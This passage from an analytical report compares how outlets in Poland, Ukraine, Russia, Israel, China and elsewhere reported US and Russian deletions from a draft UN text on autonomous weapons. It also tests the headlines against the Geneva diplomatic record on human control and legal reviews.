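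Gajewski's first example is the US military's reported use of Anthropic's chatbot to find targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. He hedges this claim with the past tense of *mieć*, which here means "is said to have used". He does not hedge his claim about Geneva this way, although both claims come from the same newspaper. His second example is Israel, which has for years been developing AI systems to analyse intelligence and plan operations. The third is the war in Ukraine, which in his view has shown the world a new kind of conflict, where drones, reconnaissance systems and image-analysis algorithms matter as much as tanks, artillery and fighter aircraft.

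The examples show that armies use AI, but they give less support to the headline because none of them describes a weapon that selects and attacks a target by itself. In the American case, a chatbot proposed targets, and Gajewski does not say who or what decided to strike them, but the case is still relevant to the deleted provision on human review. Israel's analysis of intelligence and Ukraine's analysis of images are less relevant. Gajewski could have found a better example in Ukraine, where the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no human in the loop.

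Ukraine is also the example Gajewski most likely added himself. NV and UNIAN both credit the Iranian and Israeli examples to the Post, and neither lists Ukraine with them. Viktoriia Litvinova made the same addition in Glavcom's report that morning. But Gajewski placed the war before the list of deletions, as part of his main argument, while Litvinova left it for the background at the end and Focus left it out of the body. Gajewski, a Polish technology writer, therefore gave the war more prominence than most of the Ukrainian newsrooms did in their reports on Geneva. However, he used it as evidence about technology, and he does not mention in the passage that Russia, one of his "two countries", started the war, or that Ukraine is also developing autonomous weapons.

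Below this passage is a picture of a machine called Scorpio 1000, designed, according to the caption, "for reconnaissance tasks and for killing at close range". It is unclear from the caption whether a human gives the order. Under the heading "What was actually deleted?", Gajewski then begins his list with the requirement that military AI systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. By this point he has supplied three of the four elements in Robert Entman's definition of a frame. He presents the problem as algorithms possibly taking over the decision to kill and the cause as two governments, and he conveys a judgement through the word "weakened" and the contest with the rest of the world. He hasn't proposed the fourth element, a remedy, though he comes closest when he asks whether humans will keep the final decision. The summary of the October article about Microsoft does include remedies,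 proposed by the company's president, Brad Smith: independent checks, incident reports and an emergency stop for AI agents.

### gram.pl: "allegedly"

A day later, the Polish video game site gram.pl covered the story. Maciej Petryszyn (2026) opened *AI na polu bitwy bez kontroli człowieka?* much as Gajewski had, writing that many people see AI only as a curiosity that makes silly videos and does homework, but that it has another side. He has a degree in sports journalism and describes himself as a fan of esports, football and politics, so arms control was probably not his usual subject.

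Petryszyn hedged much more than Gajewski. He named the Post early and used the hearsay form of *mieć* for what the Americans and Russians did on the last day. An AI-generated picture is captioned "The US and Russia allegedly [*rzekomo*] weakened regulations on AI-controlled weapons". The headline is less cautious. It begins with a question about whether AI will be on the battlefield without human control, then states without hedging that "the US and Russia crossed out safeguards".

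Petryszyn also quoted the anonymous source who compared the process to death by a thousand paper cuts. His version calls them "small" cuts instead of paper cuts, which loses the joke about editing a document. UNIAN and Glavcom both kept the reference to paper. Even in his version, the quotation helps explain how delegates could change a text through many small edits over a long day, without the dramatic confrontation that the Spider's Web headline suggests with "two countries against the rest of the world".

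Spider's Web got some details wrong. Petryszyn placed the delegates at a UN "assembly", while the page's description for search engines refers to a UN "council" and a "treaty". He wrote that the US and Russia had teams of lawyers almost twice the size of other countries' teams, the same misreading as in Glavcom. He also wrote that the deleted provision "absolutely required" human participation, though his next sentence describes the provision correctly.

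Unlike the opening of the Spider's Web article, Petryszyn's text proposes a remedy. He argues that autonomous weapons, like nuclear, chemical and biological ones, definitely need rules that set the scope of research and its permissible results. This is an odd remedy for Geneva, where states were discussing the weapons themselves, but it fits his ending, which is about AI research. He cites a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI who said that AI researchers sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also cites a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that badly managed AI could threaten all humanity, and President Trump's refusal to slow AI research. By the last sentence, the text is about American regulation of AI companies and no longer mentions Russia. Although he was writing for a Polish outlet, Petryszyn mentions neither the war in neighbouring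 Ukraine nor the targeting in Iran.

### Polityka: the talks in a war diary

By contrast, the weekly Polityka led with the Geneva talks in *1680. dzień wojny. Sztuczna inteligencja i roboty na polu walki* (Fiszer and Fiszer, 2026), its diary entry for 30 September, day 1,680 of Russia's full-scale war. Michał Fiszer is a reserve major and former military pilot who served on UN peacekeeping missions in the former Yugoslavia, Iraq and Kuwait and now writes for the specialist military press. His son Jacek, a defence analyst, worked on the entry with him.

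In their lead, the Fiszers credit the Post with revealing that American and Russian diplomats "jointly brought about" the removal of key provisions on control over autonomous weapons. Gajewski had used the same Polish words, *wspólnie doprowadzili do*, three days earlier, but the phrase is common enough that this could be a coincidence. In their headline, the Fiszers name neither country and ask whether people can let AI and robots "off the leash". The photograph shows Ukrainian soldiers training with a robot dog, which extends the pun and makes a Ukrainian machine the animal that might get loose.

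The next paragraph reports that day's Russian attack with about 290 drones and missiles, which badly damaged a power station and killed at least five people in the Kyiv region, including a child. The diary then mentions Ukrainian drones shot down near Moscow and a planned 27 per cent rise in Russian defence spending. The Fiszers do not claim that any of the drones chose their own targets, but they put the diplomats and the deaths within a few lines of each other, a closer connection than Focus or NV made. This is largely due to the war diary format, in which every entry relates to the war.

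The pairing of the US and Russia recurs in both gram.pl and Polityka, but the "rest of the world" does not. A single search for September coverage by Defence24, a Polish defence news site, found none, so the Fiszers' entry is the best available evidence of how Polish defence specialists presented the story.

### Keywords and readers

Websites attach keywords to articles to help search engines and readers find them. The keywords show what an editor thought an article was about or expected people to search for.

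| Outlet | Keywords or tags (translated, repeats removed) |
|---|---|
| Focus | Weapons, war, autonomous weapons, weapons with AI, AI, US, Russia, UN, control over AI |
| Spider's Web | Anthropic, OpenAI, AI, US |
| gram.pl | Technology, US, weapons, Russia, AI, politics, UN, regulations |
| Polityka | Ukraine, AI, drones, war in Ukraine, robots, Russia |

Spider's Web tagged its article with the US but not Russia, and Polityka did the reverse, although each article blames both countries. Spider's Web also used no tag for weapons, war or the UN. The Iranian example justifies its Anthropic tag. The OpenAI tag is harder to justify, because up to the list of deletions the article mentions the company only in the opening remark about the AI race. A rule against political tags doesn't explain the omission of Russia, since Spider's Web tagged its October article with "law", "European Union" and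 "Great Britain" as well as "Microsoft".

Spider's Web filed the article under "Militaria", a part of its technology pages that the menu lists between "Home and garden" and "Science". People who browse there probably like military hardware, and the recommended articles about missiles, aircraft and medical drones cater to them. The keywords would attract a somewhat different group, people who follow the big AI companies. Both groups come to the site for technology, which fits the summary's description of the Geneva deletions as possibly "one of the most important technological stories of the year".

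## Do the headlines match the diplomatic record?

Delegates in Geneva put most of their positions on record, so four claims in the headlines can be checked: that two countries stood against the rest of the world, that they changed or relaxed the rules, that they opposed human control, and that machines may now decide whom to attack. All four exaggerate something that did happen, and the claim about the rules is the least accurate.

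### Two countries against the rest of the world

The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text roughly indicates where the rest of the world stood. Thirty-nine CCW members and three observer states backed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Four more countries joined on 12 November that year, and Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* put the total at 46. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members. By the end of the September 2026 session, the total had risen to 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, according to Human Rights Watch.

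Seventy of the 128 members is a majority, but 58 had not joined them. The campaign's August briefing also gives a figure of 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, including states outside the CCW. That is about two thirds of the world's states and the best support for the Polish headline. But a government can want a treaty without having a view on the sentences that the US and Russia wanted to remove.

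The United Kingdom was the most conspicuous absentee. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a statement by the British campaign group Article 36, criticised the government for not signing in September 2025. It counted 14 NATO members among the signatories, though its own list contains 16. The UK was also missing from the list in a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted two months later. In September 2026, the UK did not oppose the chair's draft and told delegates that the chair had addressed their points sensibly.

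Governments other than the US and Russia also asked for weaker wording. Stop Killer Robots accused the US, Russia "and their allies" of trying to weaken the text, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune. In the same report, Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, named India and Israel alongside the US and Russia as key opponents of negotiations. However, United Nations transcripts from that week and the next show that several states wanted some safeguards loosened but defended others.

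| State | Wording it wanted to weaken or drop | Wording it defended or accepted | Next step it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | A human determination that each use is lawful; compulsory measures of control | "Control and human judgment" | More discussion |
| India | "In all circumstances" in the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons | Most of the draft, which it called "very promising" | Longer deliberation and exchanges of national practice |
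| China | Limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation; the word "responsible" | Human control as the core of the text | A mandate acceptable to all |
| Turkey | An unconditional duty to review new weapons | The final text, provided it created no new obligations | No step towards a binding treaty |
| Singapore | A human ability to intervene throughout an operation | The chair's compromise | More legal and technical work |
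| United Kingdom | No major deletion | The chair's draft | A new mandate with broad support |

The US and Russia also disagreed with each other on some points. On the afternoon of 3 September they argued in open session over whether humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used", words the chair had just removed. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia wanted the words restored. The American delegate objected that some rules do depend on the technology, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons. The Russian delegate said his delegation had never heard this objection before and suggested discussing it informally.

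Soon afterwards, both countries rejected a requirement to repeat the legal review of a weapon after modifying it. The US said it could not accept the provision, and Russia called it redundant and asked for its deletion. This looks more like overlapping interests than a shared plan, although the two delegations may have coordinated the following night. The public record does not fully support the word "jointly" in the Polish reports.

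The US and Russia also could not block every route to a treaty. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state may propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of members agree. According to the campaign's August briefing, a majority is 65 members. By September, 70 supported negotiations. Singapore gave the main reason for hesitating when it told the preparatory committee that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons.

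Ukraine's position was on the public record, but Focus, Glavcom and NV did not report it. In the debate on human control, apparently on 1 September, its delegate spoke mainly to support the existing text. He opposed proposals to remove the definition of control, warning that "certain actors" could use its absence to act against humanitarian law. He did not name Russia. He also supported requiring people to determine, based on an attack's expected effects, that using the weapon would be lawful. He cited as a precedent the "reasonable military commander" standard developed by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

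Two days later Ukraine accepted the chair's revised draft and said it would propose only minor edits. It mainly wanted to get the text to the Review Conference without another round of argument. So before the final night, Ukraine sided with those who wanted to keep the draft intact, even though it was developing autonomous weapons itself. However, it had not joined the call for negotiations in 2025.

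Poland's view is much harder to establish. Poland is on neither of the 2025 lists and did not speak in the preparatory committee's debate on autonomous weapons, and a search found no Polish statement about the deletions. Poland or Ukraine may have been among the roughly 30 states that joined the call for negotiations in 2026, but readers of Spider's Web had no grounds to assume that their own government belonged to "the rest of the world".

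The headline is right that the United States and Russia, the most prominent objectors, resisted provisions with much wider support. But it wrongly puts every other government on the opposing side. A majority wanted to negotiate, a few were determined opponents, and many were somewhere in between. The United States and Russia were also among the 128 members whose agreement Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced.

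### Rules that did not yet exist

UNN, Glavcom and ZN.UA described the US and Russia as having loosened, changed or weakened rules. But binding international standards specifically for autonomous weapons were "virtually non-existent", as Reuters (2026) had reported in March. The general law of war still applied after the Geneva session. It requires armies to distinguish between military and civilian targets, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions.

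The US and Russia altered the draft, but some provisions were cut before the final night. In August the chair circulated suggestions that left out a limit on the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross asked him to restore the limit, while Denmark welcomed its deletion. On Thursday 3 September he removed the paragraph on manufacturing and the requirement that weapons be explainable. His draft still required weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, so those requirements were removed between then and the early hours of Saturday 5 September.

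Human Rights Watch published a list of deleted terms, including explainability, and attributed the deletions to states including the US and Russia. The chair may have dropped explainability to satisfy them, but he did so before the final-night revision that the Washington Post described.

Omissions from a non-binding text could still influence how governments interpret existing law. In the preparatory committee, Brazil complained that the final version did not recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. A government accused of using such a weapon might argue that states had considered the prohibition and declined to affirm it. Panama tried to prevent such arguments by stating that the text could not be interpreted as conflicting with existing obligations.

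"Weakened" therefore describes the change to the draft fairly, and NV was right to specify a "draft U.N. agreement" in its headline. Focus also referred to a draft in its summary. UNN's English edition used "relaxed", which is more misleading because it suggests that armies had been following a stricter rule and no longer have to. Glavcom's headline about changed "rules for using weapons" has the same problem, although Viktoriia Litvinova explained further down that the talks were advisory.

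### Did the US and Russia oppose human control?

Focus said in its headline that the two countries had opposed human control over AI decisions on strikes. Their statements to the preparatory committee a week after the agreement do not support such a broad claim. According to the UN transcript, the Russian delegate, speaking through an interpreter, called human control "an important element" in ensuring respect for humanitarian law. He added that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. The US praised the agreed paragraphs for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment".

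The United States and Russia had been less comfortable with earlier wording. At a 2025 session, they and Israel opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia considered the phrase subjective and said it had no general relation to international law. Israel said in September 2026 that linking "human judgment" with "control" encouraged people to read the phrase as requiring continuous supervision. The change to "control and human judgment" partly addressed that concern.

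Much of the argument concerned what a person must still be able to do after launching a weapon. The chair's compromise allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Norway objected that a decision before launch would not always be enough, because commanders must take constant care and reassess an attack when circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation.

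Singapore replied with the example of air defence, where an incoming missile may leave only seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which its users can no longer call off the attack. Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control, but that if the law demanded a fresh judgement at some point, people had to be able to apply that judgement to the weapon.

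Pakistan's delegate identified the remaining disagreement with the US most clearly. The Americans had also proposed that people "give effect" to their judgements, including through measures taken before launch. If that meant only acting with care, he argued, a diligent commander would meet the requirement "whatever the system was capable of doing". He wanted commanders to be able to limit the weapon. An officer who checked the area thoroughly before launch, but had no way to stop the attack when a bus arrived, would have shown care without having that ability.

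The provision on human review of targets that the Post reported is difficult to match to this debate. None of the proposals in the open debate on human control required a person to approve every target, and the earlier draft said that human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant direct control. The closest match is a requirement for a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Turkey was still commenting on what appears to be this provision on Friday, before delegates left for their last meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. The following week, Norway listed it among the measures missing from the final text.

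The timing fits the Post's account, so this may be the provision its sources meant. If so, "human review of targets" makes the provision sound broader than it was. It would have required permission before a weapon sent to destroy tanks started attacking trucks, but not before the weapon chose one tank over another.

The final text kept the principle of human control but lost much of the detail. The Red Cross told the preparatory committee it was significant that states had affirmed the need for control and human judgement, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But it called the lack of specific operational guidance "a missed opportunity". Norway said the text listed only some of the measures needed to keep humans in control.

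Focus's headline therefore misdescribes the two governments' declared positions. Its summary, which says that they removed human review from the draft, is closer to the record. But the headline does point to a real problem, because a state that may choose its own methods can endorse human control while requiring very little of it.

### Is existing law enough?

The US presented its objections mainly as a matter of legal accuracy. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the US delegate called the remaining work "a technical exercise" and said that anything the text presented as law had to be "stated correctly and accurately". This concern may have been sincere. States belong to different treaties, and Turkey objected to a phrase from a protocol it had never joined. The UK, which was broadly content with the draft, also found inconsistent wording in the paragraphs on legal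 reviews.

Russia argued more broadly, with its delegate telling the preparatory committee that international law already applied fully to weapons that use AI and that he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He also said autonomous weapons had "big advantages" that could reduce the harm from their use. Israel told the expert group that current humanitarian law was sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. It also objected to making every change to a weapon's mission or targets depend on a human, because a system might lawfully update itself during an operation within legal and technical limits set in advance.

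National weapons reviews are an important part of the argument for relying on existing law. In these reviews, government lawyers check whether the law permits a weapon's use before an army adopts it. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) called such reviews good practice and recommended consulting legal advisers regularly during development or acquisition to identify problems early.

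Reviews offer less protection if a system changes after the lawyers have approved it. A software update might alter which objects a weapon recognises as targets, yet in September the US rejected the provision on reviewing modified weapons. However, Brazil recalled that the US had once suggested different wording. Brazil thought this wording might resolve the dispute, and noted the advantage of focusing on substantial changes to the circumstances in which a weapon could be lawfully used. A week after the session, the US named the review of modifications among the subjects on which the group needed more time.

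Campaigners reply that general rules are of little use if a machine cannot apply them. Human Rights Watch (2025) doubted that autonomous weapons could tell lawful from unlawful targets, since fighters often wear no uniform and operate among civilians. It argued that recognising a civilian, or a soldier who is trying to surrender, often means inferring intentions from subtle behaviour, which requires human emotion and an understanding of context. This objection is strongest for weapons aimed at people in towns and much weaker for missiles that attack warships at sea. Better AI could also weaken the argument about recognition.

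The ICRC (2026) argues that the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability helped put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice. During the session it added that the proposed measures reflected what armies already do and set no fixed limits on area or time. If that is correct, a government that says existing law is enough should have had little reason to delete them. The US and Israel disputed that the measures were legal requirements, and Israel considered them tools that might help in some circumstances.

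The Red Cross has the stronger argument on the need for guidance. States can agree that an attack must be lawful and still disagree widely about what a weapon's users must know about it. Austria warned in the preparatory committee of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The need for guidance does not prove that every deleted provision was already law, and a government could reasonably accept voluntary guidance while refusing to have it described as an obligation.

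### Can machines now decide whom to attack?

UNN wrote that machines may get more freedom to decide whom to attack, and Glavcom's headline dropped the "may". No state gained any new legal permission in Geneva. AFP noted in its report on the agreement that countries were already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots had made the same point about Ukraine in August.

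According to the Red Cross, the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Denmark similarly said that lawful use always requires some human involvement, although humanitarian law contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and destroy armoured vehicles in a deserted valley within the next hour. The drone could choose a vehicle by itself without automatically breaking the law, provided the commander could foresee and limit the effects and had taken the necessary precautions. In a crowded town, an attack with the same settings might be illegal. The stronger draft would have given the commander more specific instructions, including a requirement for human authorisation if the drone's mission or targets changed materially. The adopted text leaves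 more of those decisions to each state, but it does not make the attack on the town lawful.

UNN's "may get more freedom" is defensible as a comparison with a future treaty based on the stronger draft, but it is wrong as a description of what changed for armies in September 2026. The first half of the Spider's Web headline, "Artificial intelligence is to decide about death", is harder to defend because the text assigns no such role to AI.

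UNN's "whom" also makes the earlier draft sound stricter than it was. Even without the American and Russian deletions, the text would not have banned autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots both want such a ban, but Article 36 noted in 2025 that the draft did not contain one, and Stop Killer Robots was still calling for one in August 2026.

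## How media in other countries told the same story

The German news channel ntv reported at 15:58 on Saturday 26 September (16:58 in Kyiv) that the US and Russia had watered down the regulation of lethal AI weapons. This was more than four and a half hours before Focus published the first Ukrainian version. ntv's *Bericht: USA und Russland verwässern Regulierung tödlicher KI-Waffen* (2026) names the same two countries as the Ukrainian headlines, in the same order and with a similarly critical verb. Germany is not at war, so most likely all these newsrooms followed the Washington Post.

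Reports from outside Ukraine and Poland can therefore serve as a rough comparison group. A feature that appears in Germany, China and Ukraine probably comes from the common source, while one found in a single country may reflect that country's situation or just one writer's taste. The group consists of 14 texts found through web searches. Most are second-hand reports, and there are no readership figures. The European searches covered German reports on the weakening and French and Dutch coverage, so Italian, Spanish, Czech, Baltic and British media are missing.

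### Western and central Europe

ntv filed the story under politics and put the question "No human control?" above the headline. According to its summary, hundreds of diplomats met in Switzerland and made tangible progress until Moscow and Washington "make common cause" on the last day. The German idiom, *gemeinsame Sache machen*, often implies that the partners are up to no good. It resembles the "jointly" of the Polish reports and goes beyond the public record in the same way. A German editor thus found the pairing of the two countries remarkable a day before Maciej Gajewski did at Spider's Web. ntv was more cautious, however, since its headline begins with "Report" and its summary credits a US outlet.

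Reports from early September led with the agreement. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, a short item from the week after the session, opens with 128 countries reaching "the first global accord on autonomous weapons". Its fourth paragraph reports campaigners' complaint that the US, Russia and their allies had pushed all week to weaken the text. Unlike most other reports, it also mentions that the accord stops short on weapons designed to strike people directly. But it says that states affirmed "meaningful human control", when they had adopted the weaker phrase "control and human judgment".

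In the Moroccan newspaper Le Matin, *128 États se mettent d’accord sur la définition des armes létales autonomes* (2026) presents the outcome as an agreement on how to define the weapons. The English report by the French agency AFP also opens with "a text defining" them, so Le Matin probably worked from AFP's French version. Emphasizing the definition makes the agreement sound more technical than it was, because the argument on the last night was about what people must do when they use such weapons.

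The date of a report seems to have determined its lead. All the media reports in the group from the days after the session open with the agreement, and all those from 26 September onwards are about the weakening. Yet the weakening was already public in early September. Reuters and AFP both included the campaigners' complaints on 5 September. Two days later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the final report as "significantly watered down", though its headline was about the growing support for negotiations. The Post supplied a scene, documents and a short list of deletions, which were easier to turn into a headline than a general complaint about dilution.

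The Dutch chairmanship did produce a domestic angle. *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) appeared in The Hague Insider, an English-language site about Dutch foreign policy. In the rest of its headline, the "Dutch chair" hails a breakthrough and the 128 states agree on a "roadmap" for global rules. The article opens with the Netherlands welcoming the agreement, and the photograph comes from the Dutch foreign ministry. This is domestication in Gurevitch's sense, since it turns an agreement among 128 states into news about Dutch diplomacy. "Roadmap" overstates the agreement, because the states had yet to decide where the talks should go next. The opening paragraph more carefully describes the text as non-binding and short of a treaty.

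But readers far from the Netherlands got the Dutch angle too. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had announced the result on X as an important step that his country, as chair, "helped shape". AFP quoted him near the top of its report, so editors in The Hague did not have to look for a national angle. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune named Berendsen in the line below its headline and used a picture from his account.

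It is also unclear how much attention the Dutch public gave the story. A search in Dutch found no report from September, although it did return other Dutch-language news, such as Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026), an agency report on the November conference. National newspapers may well have covered the September agreement, but the evidence that it was a domestic story in the Netherlands comes from one English-language site.

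### Russia: from plain retelling to defence

Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, published two very different items on 27 September. The headline of the first, *WP: РФ и США исключили ряд пунктов из проекта контроля за военным ИИ* (Shablovsky, 2026), says that Russia and the US removed "a number of points" from a draft on control over military AI. The opening sentence says more bluntly that they removed "fundamental restrictions". Vladislav Shablovsky then mentions the large teams of lawyers and lists the deletions, which covered ethics, predictability and human review of targets.

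Shablovsky doesn't defend Russia or criticise the Post. He ends with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who had said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities bear the main responsibility and must cooperate despite their rivalry. Apart from the order of the two countries, most of this could have appeared in Focus. The newspaper of a government at war with Ukraine retold the accusation this plainly, so a plain retelling by a Kyiv newsroom is weak evidence of its attitude to Russia.

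Four and a half hours later, the newspaper's section on Russian weapons ran *Международная обстановка делает человечество беззащитным перед ИИ* ("The international situation makes humanity defenceless against AI") (Boiko, 2026). Alexander Boiko writes that the Post's account is hard to judge because "fake news" has flooded the American media, and also cites President Trump's decision to withdraw accreditation from CNN, MSNBC and Politico as a reason to doubt it. The Post was not among those outlets, and a dispute over access to a summit has no bearing on documents from Geneva.

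Boiko's other reason is better. He suggests that the lawyers may have had different ideas of what "ethical norms" are. If so, the deletions may have been an attempt to find common terms for human control, not a rejection of it in principle. This is consistent with the Russian delegate's statement to the preparatory committee in September that human control is important but states should choose its methods. But his suggestion does not explain why the two delegations deleted the disputed terms instead of defining them. Boiko also wrongly writes that the UN had explained to the Post's journalists that the text was not binding. IANS reports that the UN had not replied to them.

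The headline comes from Igor Korotchenko, a military analyst who edits the magazine *National Defence*. He considers it pointless to expect constructive agreements on autonomous weapons while new armed conflicts keep breaking out. He lists robotic platforms, gun turrets and drones that choose their own targets in the last stage of an attack, but doesn't name the war in which Russia uses drones every day. In his account, the problem comes from the general state of the world, no government is responsible, and there is no remedy.

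Boiko also writes that Russia, like China, Japan and the US, is developing software that lets AI agents scout, choose targets and use weapons. He links to an earlier article on how Russia could "orchestrate" swarms of such agents. Like UNN before him, he presents military AI as both a national achievement and an international danger, so this combination is not unique to Ukraine.

The fullest Russian defence appeared on the news site Lenta on 5 October. Its headline begins *«Контроль невозможен»* ("Control is impossible"; Leonov, 2026) and continues with the question of why Russia and the US oppose strict limits on military AI. Yury Leonov interviewed Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, who said the two countries had tried to correct the document by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law. In his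 view, other participants had blurred its content with provisions on human rights and ethics. By contrast, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots had complained that last-minute changes had "diluted" the text.

Kozyulin asked how anyone could turn human dignity into specific treaty provisions, and said that some "superficial experts" hindered the talks more than they helped. He has a point about drafting, and his argument resembles the American delegate's insistence that the text state the law accurately. It also explains the removal of ethics and the narrowing from international law to humanitarian law, but not the loss of "predictable" and "reliable", which describe how a weapon behaves and which the Red Cross considered a means of applying existing law.

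Leonov wrote that Western media had criticised both countries for "allegedly" not wanting to control autonomous weapons. He added that criticism of the US was especially sharp because the American authorities want to introduce AI throughout the military. One of the article's pictures shows the Pentagon. The article thus defends both countries but directs suspicion mainly at the US. Leonov also credited the Post with saying that the two countries had "effectively blocked" work on a binding agreement, a claim absent from the IANS and Xinhua retellings. But he explained the CCW, its protocols and the expert group's expiring mandate in much more detail than Focus, Glavcom or NV.

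In the group, only Russian media justify the deletions. They also name Russia first in their headlines, but many newsrooms name their own country first, so the order is weak evidence of how Russian media saw the story.

### Israel: a "surprising alliance"

On 28 September the Israeli news site ynet published *ברית מפתיעה* (Kahan, 2026), or "A surprising alliance", in its technology news. According to the rest of the headline, the US and Russia are acting to weaken oversight of autonomous AI weapons. The picture of Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump makes an all-night editing session among diplomats and lawyers look like a pact between two presidents. The retellings by IANS, Xinhua and NEWSru.co.il do not mention either president taking part.

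Raphael Kahan contrasted the United States and Russia with "the traditional European line", which favours strict regulation. This contrast is narrower and more accurate than "two countries against the rest of the world", since many European states did want to keep the stronger draft. But Israel has no obvious place in it. When he described the two camps, Kahan did not mention that Israel's delegate had told the expert group that existing law was sufficient, or that AFP had quoted Lex International as naming Israel among the key opponents of negotiations. He concluded more broadly that technological advantage is prevailing over attempts to stop the complete automation of war.

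Kahan's Hebrew article for ynet said the deleted provision required a person to "approve" targets, which is stricter than the "review" in other retellings. He rendered the remark about a thousand paper cuts as "death by a thousand deaths" and attributed it to people in human rights organisations, while UNIAN and gram.pl attributed it to one of the Post's anonymous sources. ynet tagged the article with AI, the US, China and weapons, but not Russia. Spider's Web had also left Russia out of its tags, so its omission probably has nothing to do with Polish politics.

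NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli site, had retold the Post's report a day earlier. Its headline, *США и Россия добились исключения из правил ООН…* (2026), says that the US and Russia got a requirement for human control over military AI removed from "UN rules". Like the Ukrainian headlines, it mistakenly calls a draft "rules" and treats one deleted provision as human control in general, so these mistakes are evidently not limited to media in a country under attack.

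The article is a short, neutral retelling that doesn't mention Israel, Gaza or Ukraine. A sentence about the war would have been easy to justify, since many Russian-speaking Israelis come from Russia or Ukraine. The editors published the article in the foreign press section and seem to have treated it as a digest of an American one.

### China and India

The Chinese text on 凤凰网 comes from the state news agency Xinhua, whose correspondent Tan Jingjing wrote it in Los Angeles. Within an hour on 27 September, it was also on Sina and 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site. The headline says that the US and Russia "were exposed" as having weakened safety provisions in UN talks on AI weapons. It names the US first, but that is the usual order in Chinese.

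Xinhua blames both countries for the deletions but devotes its last paragraph to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its similarity to the deleted provisions. A reader may infer that Washington removed from the UN text the kind of safeguards it had once adopted for itself. 凤凰网 ran the article unchanged but strengthened this emphasis by using the sentence about the directive as its search-engine description and adding a picture whose caption said the Pentagon had already used AI tools in military operations. Xinhua's article does not mention that China had also wanted to drop some limits on the use of autonomous weapons.

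IANS chose a harsher verb than most outlets, writing that the US and Russia had "forced" the removal of key safeguards. But it was also the most informative of the reports that followed the Post, because it explained the consensus rule and reported that the revised document still requires human control and judgement. Focus, Glavcom and NV left out both facts. A Ukrainian newsroom could have reported the requirement for human control and judgement without contacts in Geneva, since Human Rights Watch had published its account of the text nearly three weeks earlier.

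IANS did not report India's position. Le Poidevin had reported on 4 September that Russia, India and Turkey shared the American preference for guidelines over a binding treaty. Indian readers of IANS would have blamed two foreign governments for a position their own government partly shared.

Xinhua's report left out China's position, NEWSru.co.il's left out Israel's, and those of Focus, Glavcom and NV left out Ukraine's. Since the Chinese and Israeli outlets made the same omission, the war is not needed to explain the Ukrainian one. Journalists who retell an article tend to mention only the governments it mentions. Russian and Dutch coverage had the clearest domestic angle, and in both cases the original news already included the home government.

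### Where the war in Ukraine appears

Reuters mentioned Ukraine before the Post published its investigation. On 4 September, Le Poidevin wrote of mounting concern about "semi-autonomous weapons" in conflict zones such as Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The next day, Reuters listed the same places but referred to "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The change matters because "semi-autonomous" usually describes weapons for which a person still selects the target, while the Geneva text concerned weapons that can select targets themselves. In both articles, Reuters used Ukraine as one example of why the talks were urgent and gave no further detail about the war.

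The table covers the nine complete texts in the group and counts each agency report once, however many sites reprinted it.

| Text | Wars or conflicts named |
|---|---|
| Reuters, 4 September | Ukraine, Sudan, the Middle East |
| Reuters, 5 September | Ukraine, Sudan, the Middle East |
| AFP, 5 September | None |
| World Radio Switzerland, the following week | None |
| Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 27 September, first item | None |
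| Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 27 September, second item | "Armed conflicts", without names |
| NEWSru.co.il, 27 September | None |
| Xinhua, 27 September | None |
| IANS, 27 September | The US war with Iran; "other recent conflicts" |

Only the two Reuters texts mention Ukraine, and none of the five retellings of the Post does. Ntv and Le Matin also do not mention it in their headlines or summaries, nor does The Hague Insider in the opening of its article, nor do Kahan and Leonov in the passages where they describe the talks. The Hague Insider tagged its article "Ukraine", but it also used ten other tags, including one for the Caribbean and Latin America.

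This makes it more likely that Viktoriia Litvinova at Glavcom and Gajewski at Spider's Web added the references to the war themselves. It also makes the other Ukrainian reports look less unusual. UNIAN, for instance, took the examples of Iran and Gaza from the Post and added nothing about Ukraine, as a foreign agency might have.

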